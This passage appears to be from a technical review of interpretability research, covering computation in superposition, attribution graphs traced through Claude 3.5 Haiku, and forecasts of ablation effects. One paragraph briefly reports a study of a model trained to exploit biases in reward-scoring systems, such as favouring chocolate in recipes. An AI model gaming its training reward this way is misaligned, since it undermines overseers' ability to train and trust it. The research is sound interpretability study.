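With 10,000 neurons and p = 5%, each pair shares about 25 neurons. If only a and b are active, all 25 output 1, so the read-out, which is their average, is also 1. If a and some third feature c are active but b isn't, a shared neuron misfires only if it is also connected to c. About 5% of the 25 are, so the read-out is about 0.05 instead of 0. The error is larger for some pairs by chance, and guaranteeing a small error for every pair takes more neurons.

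The required width depends on the form of the input. If each feature arrives on its own input line, the width has to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the features arrive in superposition, it has to grow roughly as √m, which is 1,000 for a million features. These growth rates are not estimates of the width of a real layer. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor in the first result is about 25 billion for a million features.

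Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Training might therefore find such solutions easily. But the result also means that a linear probe can detect the AND of two features in a model that never uses it.

### Error-correcting layers

Later layers in a network compute with the results of earlier ones, including any errors. Hänni and colleagues therefore require that a linear read-out give each feature's value to within a small error ε on every input. A weaker condition, that some threshold on the read-out separates active from inactive cases, is not enough. They prove that two features can each meet this weaker condition even though no MLP layer can make their AND meet it.

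Even with this stricter requirement, errors could grow exponentially with depth. The construction therefore alternates AND layers with correction layers, which take features with an error of up to ε and return them with a smaller error. Rounding does this for a single feature. The function 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75) turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1, so readings of 0.1 and 0.9 become exactly 0 and 1. The actual correction layer is more complicated because it has fewer neurons than features to correct.

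Correction reduces the savings. A layer of d neurons can clean up about d^1.5 features, so a network needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer to run a deep circuit with m features per layer, or 10,000 neurons for a million features. It also needs twice as many layers as the original circuit. The paper's abstract gives the same 2/3 exponent for the pairwise ANDs, but its single-layer theorem gives √m. The result for deep circuits allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

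### Why computing takes more room than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds on network size by counting how many different tasks a network's weights can specify. Suppose a network must copy 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs in any order we choose. There are 1,000! possible orders, or about 2^8,529, so the weights must hold at least 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 1,067 weights, and a square matrix with that many entries needs 33 neurons on each side.

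The same argument applies to a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs. A network that can be set to compute any such list needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, it also needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They can represent far more features than that, because the number they can represent grows exponentially with n.

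Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. Its answers are exact, so errors don't build up when layers are chained. However, it restricts the number of active inputs even more strictly. The basic version allows only a small, fixed number, and allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by v · 2^v · log m. For ten active inputs, v · 2^v alone is 10,240.

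The pairwise-AND construction is consistent with the lower bound, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs with only about √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs in any order, and specifying the list takes many bits. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so no list has to be specified. The bound therefore limits how many arbitrary functions a model can learn, but a particular set of functions with a regular pattern may need a much smaller network.

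### Packing small networks into a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from AND gates to whole circuits. It treats each circuit as a small network with n parameters and packs T of them into one large network. If at most k circuits are active at a time, the large network needs roughly k·T·n parameters. The number of circuits it can hold therefore grows with its number of parameters, not its number of neurons.

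The scheme must handle two kinds of interference. Circuits read from overlapping directions in the residual stream, so an inactive circuit receives a little of the input meant for others. Circuits also share neurons, so an active circuit can cause a neuron to give the wrong output for another circuit. As in the AND construction, the large network has several copies of each small-circuit neuron and averages them.

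The original post got the errors wrong for networks with more than one layer. The noise grew too fast for the scheme to work, and Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, replaced it with a modified version. Here the large network has D neurons per layer, each circuit has d, and z circuits are active. The weights of the large network are a sum over all the circuits:

W = Σ_t E_t · w_t · U_t

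U_t reads circuit t's activations out of the large network, w_t holds the circuit's own weights, and E_t spreads the result over S copies of each circuit neuron. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one copy, so an active neuron in one circuit can leak at most 1/S of its signal into the read-out of a neuron in another.

The harder problem is that W contains the weights of all T circuits, including inactive ones. Signals from active circuits leak into the inactive ones, whose weights process this noise and can send it back to the active circuits in the next layer. Without correction, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits' total number of neurons, Td, exceeds the network's, D.

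Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this growth by keeping inactive circuits safely below their thresholds, so that ReLU erases small amounts of noise. Noise can then get through only at neurons that an active circuit is using, and it grows much more slowly:

noise at layer l ≈ √((l − 1) · z · T · d² / D²), for l ≥ 2

For example, take a network with 10,000 neurons per layer that holds 4,000 circuits of 10 neurons each, two of them active at a time. Together the circuits have four times as many neurons as the network. If we set the unknown constants to 1, the typical noise compared with a signal of 1 is:

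| Layer | Noise erased below threshold | Noise left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 22.9 |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula gives a capacity of about D²/(z·d²) circuits, which is 500,000 in this example. With that many circuits, the noise at layer 2 would be as large as the signal, so a working network has to stay well below that number.

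*Rotations in Superposition* tests how small T·(d/D)² has to be, using networks with hand-written weights in which each circuit rotates a two-dimensional input. The scheme worked when the value was below 0.004, and the example above is at that limit. At that limit, a network has to be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before there is any superposition, so the small networks in the test had little room for it. Large language models have much wider layers, but nobody chooses how wide their circuits are.

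### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues described what seemed to be a trained example, a toy model they called compressed computation. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them 0 at any one time. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained model had a lower average error.

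Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the model's design. The model had a residual stream and was supposed to output ReLU(x) + x, with the stream supplying the x. But the inputs entered the stream along random directions that overlapped slightly, so the stream returned a mixture of the inputs instead. The neurons were therefore really learning:

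target = ReLU(x) + M·x

M is a fixed matrix that mixes a little of each input into the others' targets. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the model no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse inputs. A model trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions of M. This suggests that the model was exploiting the mixing rather than computing 100 separate functions. The exact mechanism is still unclear, because weights built from M alone beat the simple strategy but didn't match the trained model.

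Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the latter a co-author of that paper, then found a version that probably does compute in superposition (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The higher power penalises large errors more. For example, one network might have no error on half the functions and an error of 1 on the other half, while another has the same error e on all of them. With squared error, the second network has the lower loss only if e is below 0.71, but with the fourth power it has the lower loss up to 0.84.

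With squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the simple strategy. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

Each input strongly activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer detects the codeword. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword, the second input's output was the largest in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers (the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output), which raised the loss by only 13%. The outputs are about 19% too small, which reduces the interference that an active input causes in the inactive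 outputs.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the codewords resemble the random connections in the AND construction. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar binary codes in another tiny network that has to report which of its inputs are active. But the dispute also shows that the solution depends heavily on the loss, since training the same network with squared error produced no such solution. Language models are trained with neither loss, so we can't tell from these experiments which kind of solution they tend to learn.

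### When every neuron helps with every answer

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the pairwise-AND task. The standard setup had 100 inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron in the trained network has a substantial connection to every input, whereas the constructions and codewords above connect each feature to a small share of the neurons.

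The connections take only two values, which are roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, their outputs are:

| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only first positive | B2: only second positive | C: both negative | 4·(A + C − B1 − B2) |
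|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. Each pair of inputs divides the same neurons into different groups, so the output layer can read the AND of every pair from them. A third active input adds noise, but the output layer reduces it by averaging over hundreds of neurons. With a sparse code, each neuron has less noise, but the output layer averages over far fewer of them. Newgas estimates that the dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation out. The network stayed dense even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair.

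The result may depend on the network having only one hidden layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that circuits will use few neurons, because any neuron that carries a circuit's signal also carries noise. But this noise becomes a serious problem only from the second layer onward. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks connected circuits sparsely only when their inputs were noisy, as they would be deeper in a network, whereas Newgas's network had clean inputs.

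It also had a separate set of output weights for every pair, so the task limited its number of neurons but not its number of parameters. Freezing the first layer at random values gave a similar pattern of read-outs, as the theorem about random layers suggests. Training improved on those random values, but the basic method worked without training that layer.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

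When circuits share neurons, their weights become harder to read. For example, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120° apart. To make an output neuron respond to the first feature, we give it weights that point in that feature's direction. Its connection to the first feature is then 1, but its connection to each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5, so those two features appear to inhibit the output. Only setting all the weights to zero would remove both of these unwanted connections, because no other vector in two dimensions is at right angles to both features.

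Researchers call such connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly of Anthropic wrote a note about them in July 2025. These weights have real effects, since the second feature lowers the neuron's input by 0.5 whenever it is active. But they have no function, and if two features never occur together, an interference weight between them may never affect the output.

In larger models there could be far more interference weights than useful ones. Suppose a model represents a million features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and one neuron should respond to only one of them. The neuron's connection to that feature has a weight of 1, and its connections to the other 999,999 typically have weights of about 0.03. The useful connection is still easy to find, but if the neuron also had a useful connection with a weight of 0.05, about 114,000 interference weights would be at least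 as large in magnitude. The sum of the squared interference weights would also be about a thousand times the square of the main weight.

The neuron still works because only a few features are active at a time. With ten active, the noise is about 0.1. The weights alone don't show which features occur together, so a researcher has to check which connections matter on real inputs. Even that doesn't prove that a connection has a function, because interference can also change the output.

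### What this would mean for taking models apart

Many methods for finding circuits look for a small part of the network that performs a given task, but a dense solution like Newgas's has no such part. Ablating one neuron would slightly disturb every AND, and no small set of neurons would compute any one AND accurately. Sparse codes are easier to analyze, but ablating a neuron in the 50-neuron network would still damage the 10 to 12 functions that share it.

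Finding the right features in each layer might not be enough either. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that a circuit need not line up with the layers of the large network. Copies of one of its neurons could be in different layers, so a researcher examining a single layer would find many half-finished computations. A circuit can also use several dimensions at once in ways that don't reduce to separate features.

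Circuits may be easier to separate in the weights than in the activations. In these schemes, the large network's weights are the sum of its circuits' weights, and there can't be more circuits than parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel therefore suggest recovering the circuits by splitting the weights. Researchers can test such methods on the 50-neuron network, since they now know most of how it works.

It is much less certain that large models compute this way. Most of the evidence comes from proofs and toy networks, and *Computation in Superposition*, a study of small networks that recognise valid pairs of first and last names, notes that there are few concrete examples. The schemes also need sparse activity, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Their language-model evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where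 a small change to an activation often hardly affects the output. An error-correcting layer would have this effect, but the researchers call the evidence weak, and it doesn't show that the model computes more functions than it has neurons.

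## Graphs of features traced through the model

If neurons each take part in many functions, a circuit diagram that uses them as nodes mixes those functions together. Attention heads can be just as mixed. Researchers can instead use the features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn as nodes. People can often describe what such a feature represents, and researchers can calculate how strongly each feature influences the next.

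### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for the small language model Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so they kept the remainder as a separate error term. The reconstruction and the error then add up exactly to the activation, and both features and errors can serve as nodes in a graph of the model's computation. Patching every feature separately would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each one's effect from a gradient:

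estimated effect = gradient of the model's score × (patched value − clean value)

A feature with a gradient of 0.5 whose activation falls from 2 to 0 has an estimated effect of −1. This estimate worked badly in the earliest layers, but taking the gradient at ten points between the two activation values improved it. The graph includes only the nodes and edges with the largest estimated effects.

The main test was subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Comparing node counts favors the features, because a neuron is a single number and an error node is a whole vector containing everything an autoencoder missed. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit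 that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The researchers also used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person read the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of answers that matched the biography subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating 55 neurons instead raised accuracy to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

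### A substitute for the MLP layers

Marks and colleagues needed gradient estimates because an MLP layer's non-linear function separates features in one layer from features in the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that, with that replacement, the path from one transcoder feature to another is exactly linear on a given input if the attention patterns are held fixed.

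Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this at the AI company Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

features at layer l = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · stream at layer l)

predicted MLP output at layer l = Σ over layers k ≤ l of W_dec(k→l) · features at layer k

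JumpReLU passes on any value above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because each of its features can write to many layers. When a model amplifies the same information in several layers, a set of per-layer transcoders needs a feature in each one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph leaves out even though the original model may do it.

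Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for one with 2 million features on a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on a model with 9 billion. Their own transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

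When the substitute replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because errors build up from layer to layer and it excluded any token that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, the result means that the substitute alone is a poor stand-in for the model.

### Building a graph for one prompt

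Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for every prompt before they trace anything through it:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and normalisation divisors.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, holding the patterns and divisors at their saved values.
3. At each layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict. These corrections become error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs of their own.
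4. Calculate an edge from every token, active feature and error node to every later active feature and to the likely output tokens.
5. Prune the graph.

After step 3, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. It matches by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a tangent to a curve, which agrees with the curve at one point but can be far off elsewhere.

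The edge from a feature s to a feature t is:

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how much of what s writes reaches the direction that t reads, after passing along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a feature that promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 4:

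| Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" feature | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Error node | | 0.5 |
| Total input | | 6.5 |

Every edge in the graph is linear, and the edges' contributions to a feature's input add, but the effects of removing edges may not. Removing only the "say a capital" edge lowers the feature's activation from 6.5 to 4.5, and removing only the "Dallas" edge lowers it to 5.5. Removing both leaves an input of 3.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0. The joint interaction is the drop of 6.5 minus the two separate drops, which total 3, leaving 3.5.

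Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same node. In the example, "Texas" provides 3 ÷ 6.5, or 46%, of the feature's input. If that feature provides half the input to the output token, this path gives "Texas" an influence of 23%. With A as the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is:

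A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The pruning method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the method ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, a node can rank high even if its effects on the answer cancel out.

Pruned graphs may still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

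### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or directly, without that step.

The main connections in their graph, after grouping, are:

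| From | To |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" |
| "capital" | "say a capital" |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "say Austin", and also the output directly |
| "say Austin" | the output "Austin" |
| "Dallas" | Austin features, without going through "Texas" |

The graph contains both the two-step route (the first four rows) and the shortcut (the last row). It also includes a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word, much as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

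Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's completion was no longer a capital.

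To test the two-step route most directly, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same shape as the first, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is cleaner than those of Khandelwal and Pavlick, who replaced a whole activation and so carried over other information with the intermediate result. "Sacramento" appears nowhere in the Dallas prompt, so the model must have used the inserted state to find its capital. The test doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. Some other swaps, where the inserted place was not a US state, needed stronger activations.

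### Two routes to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. In the other, features for the rough size of each number activate features for the rough size of the sum. The two paths combine to give 95.

The model needs pair features as an intermediate step because a feature that only adds separate inputs from the two numbers can't be active for every pair that sums to 5 and no others. For such a feature, the total for 1 + 4 plus the total for 2 + 3 equals the total for 1 + 3 plus the total for 2 + 4, because both sides contain the same four inputs. If the first two totals exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature would also respond to some pair that sums to 4 or 6.

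When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the ending 6, they suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. They warn against inferring much from the last digit. The 8 would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but when they inhibited the features for the ending 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would give. The experiment supports the claim that two separate paths produce the answer, but doesn't give an exact account of either.

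### How well interventions confirm the graphs

The average results are weaker than the examples. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which features affect which.

Part of that agreement is automatic, because during these tests the researchers hold attention at its original pattern and fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers. Within that range, the same calculation produces both the graph and the direct effect between two features, so the two nearly have to match. The indirect effects in later layers and the change in the model's answer are the informative results.

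Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the corrected substitute and the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the real response. The error grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model better but were no more accurate on this test, and showed signs of being slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors explain why the substitute's effect sizes are so inaccurate.

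The tests in the case studies are easier to pass. The researchers usually alter a whole group of features, try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they use negative multiples of the features' normal values. For example, one group in a graph for completing an acronym had only a minor effect at −1 times its normal value but a clear one at −5. A successful test shows that the features push the answer in the predicted direction, but it is much weaker evidence about how much they contribute when nobody has altered them.

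The published examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

### What the edges leave out

The graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model attended where it did. In large models as in small ones, this hides how an induction head finds its match. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains only an edge from "Sally" to "say Sally" and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. When the model picked 1945 as the end of the Second World War from three options labelled A to C, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but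 didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Elhage and colleagues' older methods can explain the first example, so for attention the new graphs are in some ways a step backwards.

The graphs show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph, even though switching them off is part of how the model comes to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method requires a good guess about what to compare, since the transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt.

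The edges in a graph describe one run, so a weak path doesn't guarantee that a large intervention will have a small effect. If the intervention pushes a feature past its threshold, new edges appear and others vanish. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, in the scoring systems used to train language models. Asked for the best ingredient in soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for these biases had only a weak influence on that answer, yet strongly inhibiting them changed it to "vegetables".

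Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder missed. One prompt, written in scrambled capital letters, asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Two scores measure this problem. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. On one prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37 because the chains are longer and errors can enter at more places.

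### Comparing prompts

A graph explains one output on one prompt, and the model can use different features on two prompts for what looks like the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping similar features by hand makes the graphs comparable, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement.

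Feature labels can also be wrong. In the addition study, the researchers checked features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that several labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong. Even a convincing label isn't strong evidence that training found a real unit. Shi and colleagues cite work in which some sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

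*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. A post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that the reduced graphs averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two graphs about capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Swapping the places in the prompts suggested that early and late layers differ in which features carry over. The author has low confidence that the method extends to long reasoning or adversarial prompts.

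Another approach is to skip the prompts and read the weights between features. Most of these are hard to interpret because of interference weights, the connections that exist only because features overlap. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features occur together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

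The formula changes a weight of 2 between features that never occur together to 0, which removes a good deal of interference but also removes real inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two never occur together, so the formula deletes the connection between them.

### Adding attention to the graphs

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so researchers can split it into one term for every pair of a feature at the current position and a feature at an earlier one. The largest Haiku transcoder had an average of 235 active features per token, which allows up to about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

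*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the attribution graph. Information of this kind could connect the two Aunts in the Aunt Sally example. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few shared subspaces in which queries and keys align. In large language models, it identifies subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding.

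### Work on open models

Anthropic hasn't published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have to test the method on other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traces graphs in multilingual models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces them in Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) directs the attribution at a chosen concept to study the source of the signal that a linear probe reads.

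These studies show that the method can be used outside Anthropic. They are weaker as independent checks, because they mostly use the same edge formula with the same frozen attention patterns, and so miss the same things. Their graphs may also differ in size for arbitrary reasons. For example, the multilingual study kept enough edges to account for 95% of the influence, while Ameisen and colleagues kept enough for about 98%.

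*DifFRACT* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the edges add anything. It extends the method to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. The researchers tried to override an object's default colour by altering sets of features, which they chose either from the graph or because the features tend to be active together. The sets from the graph changed the colour more often and destroyed the object less often, so the edges held information that co-occurrence alone did not. But in one of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, altering even those sets destroyed a third of the objects.

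## Predicting what an intervention will do

If researchers have split a network into the right parts and understand how the parts combine, they should be able to predict what changing one part will do. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, and for a claim near the top, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour.

The simplest effect to predict is that of removing one part. Attribution graphs do this fairly well, as the ablations by Ameisen and colleagues showed. Predicting the effect of removing many parts at once also requires knowing how close their combined effect is to the sum of their separate effects. Predicting what happens when someone strengthens a feature or rewrites a fact differs from predicting a removal, because the network then has to process something new.

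### Removing many parts at once

The best evidence that simple forecasts can work comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They call the task component modelling: predict a model's output on one input after ablating any chosen subset of its components. Their components are small, such as one filter in an image classifier or one weight vector in GPT-2. Their method, COAR, fits a separate linear function for each input:

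1. Pick a random subset of components, such as 2.5% of them, and set their weights to zero.
2. Record the output, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one.
3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times with new subsets.
4. Use linear regression to give every component a score, so that the output is approximately a constant plus the scores of the components that remain.

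They then tested the forecasts on new random subsets:

| Model | Task | Components | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Classifying small images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying larger images | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Predicting the next token in short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | Answering yes/no questions about a passage | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

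In GPT-2, each test removed about 1,600 weight vectors, and a simple sum of scores still had a correlation of 0.85 with the result, explaining roughly 72% of the variance. Measuring each component's effect alone and adding up the results works much less well, with a correlation of 0.34 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.65 for COAR.

Shah and colleagues say it isn't obvious why a linear function should fit networks with so many non-linear interactions. It fits partly because random subsets rarely expose any particular interaction. Suppose two components are the inputs to an OR gate, so that losing either one alone doesn't change the output, but losing both lowers it by 3. If each is missing from 2.5% of the subsets, both are missing from only about one subset in 1,600. The regression gives each component a score of about 0.075, so it predicts a fall of 0.15 when both are missing. The actual fall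 is 20 times larger, but both are missing too rarely for this error to affect the correlation much.

The regression also absorbs part of every interaction. If only pairs interact and each component is missing from a share α of the subsets, the fitted score is approximately:

score of A = E(A) + α · Σ_B I(A, B)

Here E(A) is the effect of ablating A alone and I(A, B) is its joint interaction with B. The score therefore reflects A's effect when other components are also ablated, which helps explain why COAR does better than single ablations. The part of an interaction that the scores can't capture is small for any one pair. At α = 2.5%, if the interaction is as large as a component's own effect, this part adds only about 2.4% as much variance as that effect.

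GPT-2's 64,512 components form about two billion pairs, though, so even small remainders could have added up to a large error. The high correlation is therefore evidence that effects mostly add over random subsets. It is much weaker evidence about ablating a circuit, because researchers choose a circuit's components because they work together, and self-repair is concentrated in such groups.

Some targeted removals went as planned. Shah and colleagues used the scores to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Ablating them cut the model's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. They also trained a ResNet-18 to call any image with a blue square an aeroplane. Ablating 25 of its filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

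### Which feature will change the answer

Steering means trying to change a model's behaviour by altering a feature or adding a vector to its activations. Whether steering with a feature will do anything is often hard to tell from the feature's description. For example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, describe two features that are active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and directly promote green-related words. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other does nothing.

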